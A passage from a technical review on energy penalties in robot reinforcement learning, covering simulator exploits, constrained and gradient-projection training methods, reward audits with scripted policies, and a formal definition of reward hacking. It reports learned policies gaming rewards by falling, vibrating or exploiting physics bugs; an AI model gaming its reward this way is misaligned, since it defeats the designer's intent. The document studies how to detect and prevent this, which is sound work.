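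When a mass on a spring oscillates at angular frequency ω, each Euler step of length Δt multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²Δt², so faster oscillations gain energy much faster. With 5 ms steps, a mass that oscillates once every two seconds gains about 5% in a second, while one that oscillates five times a second ends that second with 130 times its original energy. Most current robot simulators use integration methods that avoid this steady growth, but these methods don't fix errors in contacts.

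Sims also found that creatures could launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code. Later, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed those cells back out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. To fix this, the researchers increased the damping at ground contacts, set a larger minimum body size and adjusted the rule for choosing the time step.

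The researchers selected these creatures for speed or jumping, not for low energy use. The results show that a search can find free energy, but not that an effort penalty makes this more likely. Feldt's 1997 experiment on braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier is a more direct example of a hacked physical cost. The score favoured low mechanical stress. Evolution produced braking forces so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, so the most violent braking could get a perfect score.

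Simulator errors have also defeated an energy penalty on a current robot, the Go2 that Kordos and colleagues trained without joint limits.

A robot can also get energy from its starting pose, even when the simulator has no errors. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault. A penalty on joint work would not have counted the energy from the fall. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began rewarding motion.

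### When the action is a target angle

Many walking policies output target angles, which the joint controller turns into torque:

τ = K_p(q_target − q) − K_d q̇.

When a policy's actions are target joint angles, a penalty on the size or rate of the action applies to those targets. For the A1 that Agarwal and colleagues trained, the position gain K_p was 40 N·m per radian, so a joint holding 20 N·m at rest has a target half a radian, or 29°, from its actual angle. If the target doesn't change, the action-rate penalty is zero even though the motor is heating up.

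Penalising the size of the action doesn't solve this, because a small action doesn't always mean low torque. On Solo12, the action is an offset from a standing pose, so an action of zero sets the joint targets to that pose. If the robot's weight bends a joint away from its target, the motor still has to produce torque. Holding a leg in the air in a very different pose takes a large action but little torque.

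Torque can also change while the action stays the same. Solo12's policy acts 100 times a second, while its simulator runs 1,000 steps a second. When a foot hits the ground, the impact moves the joint away from its target, so the torque can jump between two identical actions. A torque penalty sampled only when the policy acts could miss that jump. Aractingi and colleagues use action-rate penalties to reduce vibration and jitter, and a separate term to measure power losses.

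A joint can carry a load with no motor torque by resting against its mechanical stop, much as a person stands with locked knees. Any penalty on that joint's motor torque or work is then zero. This may save energy on a real robot too, because a physical stop carries load without using power. But it can damage the robot, a risk that is missing in simulation if the simulated stop never wears out.

Ayyıldız and Polat stopped the knee 5° short of straight, partly to keep the simulated contacts stable, but the robot could still lean on that stop. Effort penalties seem to favour straighter legs. Solo12's body rose by about 2 cm as the weight on power losses increased from 0 to 10, and Go2 also stood as tall as it could under the policy that minimised torque. Straighter legs need less torque at the knee even when no joint rests on a stop.

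### Which measure comes closest to the battery?

Motor current is proportional to torque whether or not the joint is moving, which is the case for penalizing absolute torque. But the battery current can differ from the motor current. A motor at rest needs only a low voltage, so its electronics can supply it with a large current while drawing a small current from the battery at a higher voltage. With a 30 V battery, the joint in the first table draws 1.3 A from the battery when it holds 20 N·m and 4 A when it drives at 4 rad/s, although the motor current is the same in both cases.

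Measurements on the Go2 in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* show a similar difference. The factory controller applied an average torque of 3.97 N·m both when standing indoors and when walking on concrete, but it drew 35% more battery current when walking. When three walking controllers were compared on rubber matting, concrete and grass, absolute torque and battery current ranked them in the same order on each surface. The outdoor figures come from only two trials each, but they suggest that absolute torque is a reasonable way to compare similar gaits but a poor way to compare different activities.

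Aractingi and colleagues argue for their power-loss model over separate penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration. They trained Solo12 policies both ways and tested them in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s. With a power weight of 2, the robot used 12.0 W and missed the commanded velocity by 0.121 m/s, compared with 15.5 W and almost the same error, 0.122 m/s, under the three separate penalties. A power weight of 1 beat the separate penalties on both measures, at 13.7 W and 0.092 m/s.

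This is fairly good evidence that a single power term works better than three terms with unrelated units. Aractingi and colleagues point out that it is also easier to tune. But the power figures come from simulation, not a battery, and apparently from the same loss model used to train the winning policies. Better weights on the three separate terms might also have narrowed the gap. The policy trained with separate penalties stood tallest, at 0.27 m, but used more power than most of the others, so a robot's height is not a reliable guide to its efficiency.

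*Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* calibrates power curves for DoubleBee, a robot with both wheels and propellers. In these curves, propeller power rises roughly with thrust to the power of 1.5, so 30% more power gives only about 19% more thrust. A penalty on the size of the command would not capture this relationship. On 6 cm steps, the simulated robot drew 286 W, and the real one averaged 275 W over its successful climbs. These figures should differ more, because the simulated one covers only the wheels and propellers, while the measured one covers the whole battery.

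Even this calibrated model calculates wheel power from the commanded speed, so it ignores the extra current that a stalled wheel draws. In the hardware tests, the robot used the most energy, 1,788 J, in a run where its body jammed against a step. Successful climbs of two steps used an average of 823 J. The propellers may have used much of the energy in the jammed run, so the stalled wheels don't necessarily explain the difference.

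In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Nai and colleagues (2025) instead learned an energy model from data. They ran an already trained policy on a real robot, recorded the robot's power use and trained a model to predict it. They then fine-tuned the policy with the predictions as an extra reward, and repeated the cycle. Such a model can include losses that are hard to write down, such as those in the electronics. But it is reliable only for motions similar to those in its data, and fine-tuning favours any motion whose power use the model underestimates. New measurements in each cycle should correct some of these errors, but they require more time on the robot.

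### When two measures disagree

The DoubleBee researchers compared their policy, which varies thrust continuously, with a controller that switches between two thrust levels. On 6 cm steps, the switching controller drew an average of 264 W, compared with 286 W for the continuous policy. But in episodes where the robot climbed exactly one step, the switching controller used 707 J and the continuous policy used 658 J. A penalty on power therefore favours the switching controller, even though the continuous policy uses less energy to climb a step.

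Ayyıldız and Polat found a similar disagreement between power and torque. They trained their simulated humanoid to walk in three ways: with each arm swinging opposite to the leg on its side, as people do; with each arm swinging in phase with that leg; and with both arms fixed. They trained each version with five seeds. The table gives absolute joint power and absolute torque, both divided by walking speed.

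| Arm motion | Power, flat ground (J/m) | Torque, flat ground (N·m per m/s) | Power, uneven ground (J/m) | Torque, uneven ground (N·m per m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite to the legs | 546 | 210 | 482 | 204 |
| In phase with the legs | 557 | 190 | 554 | 189 |
| Fixed | 534 | 196 | 491 | 187 |

The robot with fixed arms walked about a third more slowly on flat ground, so Ayyıldız and Polat warn against treating its low power as an efficiency gain. The two gaits with swinging arms are easier to compare. On flat ground, the unnatural in-phase swing required 2.1% more power per unit of speed than the natural swing but 9.8% less torque. On uneven ground, it required 14.9% more power and 7.1% less torque. A torque penalty would therefore favour the in-phase swing, even though a power penalty would favour the natural one.

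Experiments on people are consistent with the power measure. Ayyıldız and Polat cite a finding that in-phase arm swing increases the metabolic energy used in walking by up to 26%. But muscles use energy differently from electric motors, so this doesn't show which gait would drain a robot's battery faster.

Whether in-phase or natural swinging uses less energy on a robot depends on its motors. If winding heat rises with the square of total torque and is added to the absolute joint power, in-phase swinging uses less energy per metre on flat ground when the natural gait produces more than about 120 W of winding heat, or 14% of its mechanical power. Many motors could lose that much. On uneven ground the threshold is about 1,150 W, which exceeds the mechanical power, so the natural swing probably uses less energy there. That conclusion is tentative because the power results varied more between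 terrains than between the two gaits.

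## Which training methods keep the energy cost from overriding the task?

A penalty weight that works for one task can fail on another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run, using several weights for a penalty on the sum of absolute joint torques. Weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task returns, though the torques differed. At 0.1, the dog crawled instead of running. But 0.1 worked well for walking, and a humanoid learning to sit down did equally well with 0.01 and 0.1.

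This is evidence against reusing a weight from one task in another, but it doesn't rule out fixed weights, since 0.01 was safe for both running and sitting. If a designer had chosen 0.1 for walking, the dog would have crawled when the task changed. Liang's quadruped and the pushed mass had the same problem, because both needed a smaller weight for faster movement.

Changing the weight of the energy penalty during training can help. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) splits training into two stages to avoid policies that save energy by staying still, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a heuristic that adapts the effort weight throughout training. Three other methods set the balance more systematically, using an energy budget, a second policy or a correction to the gradient.

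### Giving the robot an energy budget

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement-learning problem with limits added. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner looks for the policy π with the highest return J(π) among those whose expected total cost C(π) stays within a budget b. The usual way to solve it is to maximise

J(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

while adjusting λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

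λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b)).

Here η is a small step size. If the robot uses more energy than the budget allows, λ rises and energy matters more. If it uses less, λ falls, but never below zero. λ is still a penalty weight, but the algorithm finds it based on the budget the designer chooses.

In the pushed-mass example, with a fixed λ of 0.1 and one second to cover a metre, the best push covered 77% of the distance and took an effort of 1.77. Setting a budget of 1.77 instead gives the same push, and λ settles at 0.1. With two seconds, the full metre takes an effort of only 0.375, which is within the budget, so λ falls to zero and the mass goes all the way. A fixed λ of 0.1 would stop it at 96%. With half a second, the same budget moves the mass only 27% of the way.

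A budget therefore doesn't limit performance on an easy task, but it takes priority over the task when a hard one requires exceeding it. Once the robot is within its budget, it has no incentive to use less. In the two-second case, a push that took four times the necessary effort would score as well as the most efficient one.

*ECO*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, applies the method to BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. The budget covers absolute joint power in the legs. It was 60 J per 24-second episode for walking at 0.1 m/s, an average of 2.5 W, and 80 J at 0.2 m/s. A second constraint, with its own multiplier, kept left and right movements symmetrical. Without it, the robot met the energy budget with an unnatural walk.

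Huang and colleagues compared the result with a standard reinforcement-learning policy and with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot. The table gives average motor power over ten runs, at a commanded speed of 0.1 m/s in the Gazebo simulator and at about 0.12 m/s on the physical robot.

| Controller | Simulator (W) | Physical robot (W) |
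|---|---|---|
| MPC | 9.27 | 9.12 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3.15 | 3.91 |
| ECO | 2.37 | 1.75 |

The paper claims that ECO uses about 6 times less energy than MPC and 2.3 times less than standard training. Those ratios come from a graph of single runs. The ten-run averages on the robot give ratios of 5.2 and 2.2, and the simulator results give 3.9 and 1.3. The researchers selected hardware runs with similar speeds, and power varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 5 W for MPC. All these figures are for motor power, not battery draw.

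The sixfold figure is weak evidence about the effect of constraints, because the paper describes no attempt to tune the MPC controller for energy. The standard policy is a fairer comparison. Huang and colleagues tried nine energy weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Small weights didn't save energy, and large ones made the robot fall. However, they kept the symmetry weight fixed at 0.1, while ECO adjusted both of its multipliers.

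Once its multipliers settle, ECO maximises an ordinary penalised reward with those final weights. If it still outperforms every fixed weighting in the sweep, then either the sweep missed the right combination or the way the weights changed during training mattered. ECO's multipliers start at zero and rise when the robot breaks a limit, much like the penalty schedules that help robots learn to move instead of standing still. Training a standard policy from scratch with ECO's final weights would show which explanation is right.

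ECO also needed some tuning. The researchers saw that a standard policy used about 100 J, tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J, and chose 60 J. They also needed a separate budget for each speed. A budget in joules is easier to reason about than an abstract weight, though, and the method wasn't sensitive to η, which they varied a hundredfold.

### When the budget is too small, or the episode too short

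If no walking gait fits the energy budget, the robot can still meet it by standing still or falling. The multiplier λ keeps rising while the robot exceeds the budget, until saving energy outweighs everything else in the reward. If even the lowest-energy behaviour exceeds the budget, λ never levels off, so a continuing rise is a warning that the budget may be impossible to meet. Of the five budgets in the ECO search, 60 J was the smallest at which the robot learned within 1,500 training iterations to stay up about as long as the standard policy.

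A robot can also meet an energy budget for a whole episode by falling early, so meeting the budget means little unless the robot also stays up. At 5 W, a robot breaks a 60 J limit if it walks for 24 seconds but meets it if it falls after 12. The lost task reward discourages this, though a large enough λ can outweigh that loss. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with another constrained method, interior-point policy optimisation, which uses a fixed coefficient instead of a multiplier. The robot exceeded the energy budget with a coefficient of 1 and met it with a coefficient of 10, but its episodes became shorter at the higher setting. Episodes also became much shorter under ECO when the researchers added three more constraints, on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact. They attribute the first result to overly cautious behaviour and the second to a harder search,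 so neither result shows that the robot fell to save energy.

Limiting average power over the steps the robot completes removes this particular advantage of stopping early. ECO may already do this, since the paper mentions averaging over each training batch, but its published energy formula is a discounted total with a discount factor of 0.90. At 100 steps a second, nearly all of that total comes from the first half second, and a limit of 60 would allow a steady 6 W. The trained robot used 2.2 W in the training simulator, so the code probably enforced something closer to the intended average. The paper also prints the update for λ with a minus sign, which would lower the penalty when the robot exceeds the energy limit, although the text gives the correct direction.

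Kordos and colleagues treated hardware limits, such as maximum torque and joint speed, as constraints and kept energy as an ordinary penalty that increased during training. When their Go2 robot broke a limit, the algorithm reduced the reward for that step and all later ones, as if the episode might have ended there. The robot exceeded its most frequently broken limit on 0.5% of steps, compared with 1.9% when ordinary penalties enforced the same limits and 53.4% when the limits were not enforced. Only one of the three penalty weights they tried produced a stable trot.

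The comparison is good evidence that constraints can be easier to set than penalties, though it tested hardware limits rather than energy. The energy penalty could still override the task in this method. Adding it lowered the average terrain difficulty the robot reached from 3.72 to 3.11 on the study's scale.

### Matching a policy trained on the task alone

To protect the task instead of the budget, the constraint has to apply to the task reward. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, look for the policy that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible. Nobody knows in advance how well that is, so they train a second policy to find out. Each round of training has three steps:

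1. Update the reference policy π′ using the task reward alone.
2. Update the main policy π to maximise αJ(π) − F(π), where F is its energy cost and α is the weight on the task.
3. Compare the task returns of the two policies. If π earns less than π′, raise α. If it earns more, lower α.

Ideally, the pushed mass covers the whole metre with the tapered push, which takes an effort of 3, rather than the constant push, which takes 4. The energy term then affects only the choice between pushes that do the task equally well. With a smooth task reward, however, the mass stops slightly short for any finite α, so α would have to rise forever to match a perfect reference. Real reference policies are imperfect, so α may settle.

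*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) introduced the approach to stop exploration bonuses from distorting the task. Mahankali and colleagues applied it to a simulated Unitree Go1 quadruped, using an energy formula fitted to the robot's battery consumption. The formula adds mechanical power, motor heating and a constant 42 for the battery, then subtracts a survival bonus of 200 to stop the robot from ending episodes early.

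The method was compared with ordinary training at nine fixed energy weights, including zero, using three random seeds each. On flat ground, it earned more task reward than every fixed-weight policy at every commanded speed up to 1 m/s, but used slightly more energy than the best-tuned policy. On ground with 15 cm of roughness, it earned more task reward than the best-tuned policy above 0.4 m/s and used less energy.

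The methods differed most when the task was to run as fast as possible. The two-policy method reached 2.86 m/s, while ordinary training reached 2.12 m/s without an energy penalty and at most 1.64 m/s with one.

This result is hard to explain as a better trade-off between speed and energy. A policy trained only for speed should be at least as fast as one that also saves energy, so its 2.12 m/s means its training hadn't found the fastest gait. The researchers estimate that their smallest penalty was about a tenth of the task reward, yet it cut the top speed by 27%. Avoiding such a small penalty entirely wouldn't make up for that loss, so the search probably failed there too. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that varying the weight during training helped. If so, the main benefit here was a better search rather than protection from the energy term.

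The comparison with fixed weights also understates how much tuning was involved. The researchers started the energy weight at 0.005 for flat ground and 0.0002 for rough ground and top speed, but did not say how they chose these values. On the physical robot, the two-policy method reached about 2.5 m/s, against 1.5 m/s for a policy trained with a fixed weight of 0.01. The researchers judged the fastest ordinary policy too unsafe to deploy. The hardware tests measured speed but not energy, so any energy saving has been shown only in simulation.

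A weak reference policy can undermine the method. If π′ never learns to walk, π can match it by standing still, and α will fall until energy dominates. This didn't happen on the rough ground, even though training on the task alone worked badly there. But *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) reports the weakness in a broader test on 29 simulated tasks, with five seeds each and hand-designed guiding rewards in place of an energy cost. The two-policy method did better than training on the task alone but no better than training on the guiding rewards alone.

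Lee and colleagues got better results by using a policy trained on the guiding rewards as the reference. This works when a policy can learn the task from those rewards, but it wouldn't work if the added term were only an energy penalty. A policy trained only to save energy would barely move, so any robot could match it.

### Removing the conflict from the gradient

PEGrad, the method that Peri and colleagues propose, needs neither a budget nor a second policy. It changes each training update instead. Two critic networks predict the future task reward and the future torque separately. From these the algorithm computes two gradients with respect to the policy's parameters. Stepping against g_R improves the task, and stepping against g_E lowers the torque. The algorithm removes from g_E the part that lies along g_R:

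p = g_E − [(g_R · g_E)/(g_R · g_R)] g_R.

The remainder p is perpendicular to g_R, so a very small step along p leaves the task return unchanged. If p is longer than g_R, the algorithm shrinks p to the length of g_R. It then passes g_R + p to the optimiser, which updates the parameters.

Suppose that a policy has only two parameters, with g_R = (3, 4) and g_E = (−10, 5).

- The product g_R · g_E is −30 + 20 = −10, so the two gradients conflict.
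- Since g_R · g_R = 25, the formula gives p = (−10, 5) + 0.4 × (3, 4) = (−8.8, 6.6).
- This has length 11 and g_R has length 5, so the algorithm shrinks p to (−4, 3).
- The combined gradient is (3, 4) + (−4, 3) = (−1, 7).

To first order, the task improves at a rate equal to the dot product of the combined gradient and g_R, which is −3 + 28 = 25, the same as with no energy term. With a fixed energy weight of 1, the combined gradient would be (−7, 9) and the rate would fall to 15. With a weight of 3, the rate would be −5, so the update would make task performance worse.

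A step of any real size also depends on how the task loss curves. If its curvature is at most κ in every direction and the learning rate is α, the loss changes by at most

−α|g_R|² + ½κα²(|g_R|² + |p|²).

Because p is never longer than g_R, this can't be positive if α is at most 1/κ. Without the shrinking rule, the example would need a learning rate about a third as large for the same guarantee. That is a reason to use the rule, but the paper's only justification is that it worked well across several settings.

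The guarantee also assumes that the optimiser steps directly along the combined gradient. Peri and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately and can turn a step perpendicular to the task gradient into one that affects the task. On its first step, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each component. It would turn the combined gradient (−1, 7) into (−1, 1), which improves the task at a rate of only 1, whereas the task gradient (3, 4) alone would become (1, 1) and improve it at a rate of 7. The distortion varies in later steps because they use running averages. Projecting the energy step after Adam's rescaling would avoid this distortion.

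When the task gradient is close to zero, the shrinking rule makes the energy step equally small. This helps early in training, when the task signal is weak and the energy penalty could otherwise dominate the updates. But it also slows energy saving once the robot does the task well, when many gaits may work equally well. With plain gradient steps, the total distance the parameters move to save energy can't exceed the distance they move for the task. In practice, the algorithm estimates the task gradient from samples, so the estimate never quite reaches zero and some energy saving can continue. However, the direction the projection protects is then mostly noise.

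### How well does PEGrad work?

Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks with three seeds each. They report a 64% reduction in energy at similar task performance, described as an average in the paper's introduction and a maximum in its conclusion. They measured energy as absolute torque and compared PEGrad with ordinary training without their added penalty. On four of the six quadruped and dog tasks, PEGrad also achieved a better combination of return and torque than a sweep of four fixed penalty weights. This second comparison is more useful because few designers would deploy a robot with no effort penalty.

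Peri and colleagues also tested a variant based on PCGrad, an earlier method that treats all objectives as equally important. The variant changed the energy gradient only when it conflicted with the task, and it had no shrinking rule. It earned almost no reward on all four humanoid tasks, and the robot fell over while using little torque. They suspect the missing rule caused this failure. The curvature bound supports that explanation, but the variant differed from PEGrad in two ways, so the test can't show which difference was responsible.

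Gradient correction can also keep progress on the task from overriding the energy reward. *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied PCGrad to simulated swarms of tiny swimmers. The energy reward held steady at 0.60 to 0.65 with PCGrad, but fell to near zero when the researchers just added the gradients, because progress dominated.

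In indoor tests on a physical Unitree Go2 walking 3.66 m, the PEGrad policy drew 19.7% less battery current than a policy with a fixed torque weight of 0.0002, and 12.5% less than the factory controller. Outdoors, it drew about 25% less than the fixed-weight policy on concrete and about 8% less on grass. When the robot stood still, PEGrad drew slightly more current than the fixed-weight policy, though the difference was within the spread between trials.

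These are direct measurements of current, which neither ECO nor Mahankali and colleagues report from their robots. But the comparison has weaknesses. The robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded outdoors, which may account for part of the saving there. The researchers chose the fixed weight for its task reward rather than its efficiency. And according to the published reward table, the fixed-weight policy penalised squared torque while PEGrad minimised absolute torque, which may explain some of the difference.

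### Has anyone compared the three methods?

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated any of these results or tested all three methods on the same robot. Peri and colleagues describe the two-policy method but didn't run it. The ECO paper compares its method with standard training, MPC and other constrained algorithms. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, from September 2026, discusses ECO but compares only versions of its own training. The 29-task test by Lee and colleagues comes closest to replicating the two-policy method, but it came from the same laboratory and did not isolate energy. *DAMPER* (2026) cites PEGrad and similarly prioritizes the return over smooth motion, which extends the idea to a different penalty.

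For now, the choice depends mostly on whether the energy limit or task performance must take priority. An energy budget suits a robot with a fixed energy supply, if its owner can accept slower or less reliable work. The two-policy method and PEGrad suit a robot that has to do the job first and save energy where it can. Both protect only the task reward as written, so if a robot can earn that reward by scooting along the ground, they will allow scooting and optimize it to use as little energy as possible.

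None of the three methods corrects a bad energy measure. ECO's budget doesn't count the current a motor draws while holding a load still. Early PEGrad experiments produced Go2 gaits that lowered torque by raising the body or dragging two legs, even though the algorithm worked as designed.

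## How can the reward be checked before training?

None of these training methods fixes a reward that scores the wrong behaviour highest. A designer can catch many such faults before training by writing a few simple policies by hand, running each one in the simulator and comparing their returns. If falling over earns a higher return than walking, the reward needs changing.

### Scoring scripted policies

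Suppose a robot should walk at 1 m/s, with this reward per step:

exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) − 0.004P − 0.1.

Here v is the forward speed in m/s and P is the mean absolute joint power in watts. The discount factor is 0.99, so a constant reward adds up to 100 times its value per step over a long episode. All rewards are zero after a fall.

Walking at the right speed with 150 W of joint power earns 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3 per step, for a return of 30. Standing still earns 0.018 − 0.1 = −0.082 per step, for a return of about −8. Falling at once gives a return of about 0. Walking has the highest return, but a robot that has not yet learned to walk gets a higher return by falling than by standing still.

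The table adds three policies and two changes to the reward. The power figures are illustrative. In a real audit, the simulator would supply them.

| Scripted policy | Speed (m/s) | Power (W) | Return as written | Return with power weight doubled | Return with +0.1 instead of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | 150 | 30 | −30 | 50 |
| Walk clumsily | 1 | 250 | −10 | −110 | 10 |
| Stand | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 12 |
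| Lie down without ending the episode | 0 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 12 |
| Tremble on the spot | 0 | 60 | −32 | −56 | −12 |
| Fall at once | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these scripts are short. Holding the joints at their default angles makes the robot stand, switching off the motors makes it fall, and adding random noise to the joint targets makes it tremble. A walk is harder to script, but a conventional controller or a policy from an earlier project can provide one. Without either, the designer can still calculate how efficient a walk has to be. Under the reward as written, walking at 1 m/s scores higher than falling only if it takes less than 225 W.

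Doubling the power weight lowers that limit to about 112 W. The 150 W walk then returns −30, and falling is the best policy in the table. If power is proportional to speed, the best walking speed at the doubled weight is 0.83 m/s, but walking at that slower speed still returns about −20, which is worse than falling.

The comparison includes a clumsy walk because a learner's first steps are rarely efficient. Under the reward as written, walking clumsily at 1 m/s and 250 W scores worse than falling, so training may steer the robot away from walking even after it has learned to do it. Changing the constant from −0.1 to +0.1 removes the incentive to fall, but standing then scores slightly more than the clumsy walk.

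Lying down ties with standing because P counts only mechanical power, and neither policy moves a joint. If the designer adds, say, 40 W of winding heat for standing, the return for standing drops to −24 while lying down stays at −8. The more accurate energy term makes lying down more attractive than standing, which is a good reason to rerun the whole table after every change. The script also tests the rule for ending episodes. If the rule treats a robot on its belly as fallen, lying down scores about 0 instead of −8.

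Trembling on the spot scores badly, as it should. But if the robot could tremble its way forwards at 1 m/s with less than 150 W of joint power, it would outscore the walk, because nothing in this reward penalises vibration. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, a Go2 that vibrated its legs earned nearly as much reward as one that trotted properly.

Scripted policies have exposed a fault in the walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a widely used benchmark for simulated humanoids. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, examined 67 policies learned with these rewards. Nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked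 in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the fault lay in the rewards themselves. Only two people rated the movements, and both were authors, but most people would agree that rocking in place is not walking.

### Reading the reward term by term

A designer should be able to write down what each reward term is for and what result would show that it worked. The constant −0.1 fails this test because it penalizes time, and in this example the robot can end the penalty only by falling. A time penalty makes sense when the robot has a goal to reach, because reaching the goal ends the penalty.

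A penalty weight is easier to judge when it has units. At 0.004 per watt, for example, 250 W of joint power cancels a perfect tracking score. An engineer who knows the robot can say whether that is reasonable, which is hard to do from 0.004 alone.

Some terms also depend on how often the policy acts. Suppose the designer raises the control rate from 50 to 100 steps a second and the robot makes the same smooth movement as before. The size of each term per step then changes as follows:

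- Tracking, power and squared torque stay the same.
- Work in joules per step halves.
- The squared action rate falls to a quarter, because each change of command is half as large.
- A squared second difference, like the one in Bohlinger and Peters's reward, falls to a sixteenth.

The smoothness terms have almost vanished, although their weights are unchanged. At the higher rate, a discount factor of 0.99 also gives a horizon half as long in seconds. Raising it to 0.995 restores the horizon, but the per-step terms then add up to twice as much, so a one-off penalty for falling counts for half as much relative to them.

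The audit must score the reward that the learner receives after any clipping or rescaling. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of current training systems that can affect shaping guarantees. For example, if a normaliser subtracts the average reward, a robot that walks exactly as well as usual earns zero per step, the same as one that has fallen.

A term that is supposed to be potential-based shaping has to meet the conditions on its state, discount, size and final value. The designer can also test it numerically by scripting two different movements with the same start state, end state and duration. If the term's discounted total differs between them, the term is not potential-based shaping. Equal totals for a few such pairs are some evidence that it is, but not proof.

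Loops need a similar check. A loop is a movement that returns the robot to where it began, such as sitting down and standing up, or walking in a circle. If a loop does nothing for the task but earns more reward than standing still for the same time, the learner can repeat it forever. The check can't be fully automatic, because each stride of a good walk also returns the joints to their starting angles, and that loop should earn reward. Someone has to decide whether a loop that earns more than standing still helps with the task.

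### What the checks found in driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, collected eight such checks and applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars, reviewing 19 publications and studying ten of them closely. Four of the checks identify faults in the reward: unsafe shaping, ranking outcomes differently from people, accepting too much risk, and loopholes that trained policies exploit. The other four give warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

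In one check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could score both cars under nine of the ten rewards, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven of those nine. The reward in the walking example has the same fault, since falling scores higher than standing.

They did not discount rewards in these calculations, because they wanted to know which outcome each designer had specified as better. To predict what a learner will do, the audit should use the learner's discount factor. Both methods give the same result in the walking example because the rewards arrive at a steady rate, but the results can differ when a large reward comes at the end.

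Knox and colleagues also measured how much risk each reward accepts. Take a bad outcome A, a safe one B and a good one C, with returns G(A), G(B) and G(C). The indifference point is the probability p at which

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

If the probability of C is above p, gambling on C scores higher than settling for B. For the driving rewards, B was staying parked and the gamble was setting off. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, setting off would have scored higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

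The same calculation applies to the walking robot with the +0.1 bonus. Standing returns 11.8, walking 50 and falling 0, so p is 11.8/50, or about 24%. Trying to walk scores higher on average than standing, even if the robot falls at once three times out of four. An owner who will accept only a 1% chance of falling needs a fall penalty of about 3,770, far larger than anything else in this reward.

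A penalty that large could keep a policy from moving at all early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, much like the schedules for effort penalties.

The warnings apply well to effort penalties. The power term in the example omits one outcome, the heat generated by holding a load. Rewards that penalise torque, power and acceleration together may count the same effort several times. Incomplete descriptions were common in driving research too, where only one of the ten closely studied papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

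*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also about driving, found no other comprehensive way to validate a reward. It notes that driving is too complex for anyone to check by hand whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour. Legged robots have the same problem in principle, but their recorded failures are mostly variations on standing, falling, crawling and trembling, so a short list of scripts probably catches many of them.

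### Can a proxy be safe to maximise?

A designer might hope for a guarantee that covers every policy, including the ones nobody thought to script. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined what such a guarantee would require. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true objective and J₂ the expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

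J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another improves it while making the true result worse.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all possible policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score. A reward that is only approximately right can therefore be hacked.

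The reason is easiest to see if a policy can toss a coin at the start of an episode. With the +0.1 bonus, a robot that walks on heads and falls on tails has an expected return of 25, compared with 11.8 for standing. An owner who accepts only a 1% chance of falling would much rather it stood. The reward and the owner's preferences both rank walking best and falling worst, but they rank the coin toss and standing in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. To remove every such conflict, the reward would have to match the owner's exact indifference point for every policy. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies that can't toss a coin at the start, as long as they can choose each action at random. Ignoring policies that score far below the best under the proxy doesn't remove the problem either.

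A proxy can more easily be unhackable over a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any true objective and any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither equivalent to the objective nor constant. An imperfect reward can therefore rank all six scripted policies correctly, so passing the table's check shows only that the reward ranks those six correctly.

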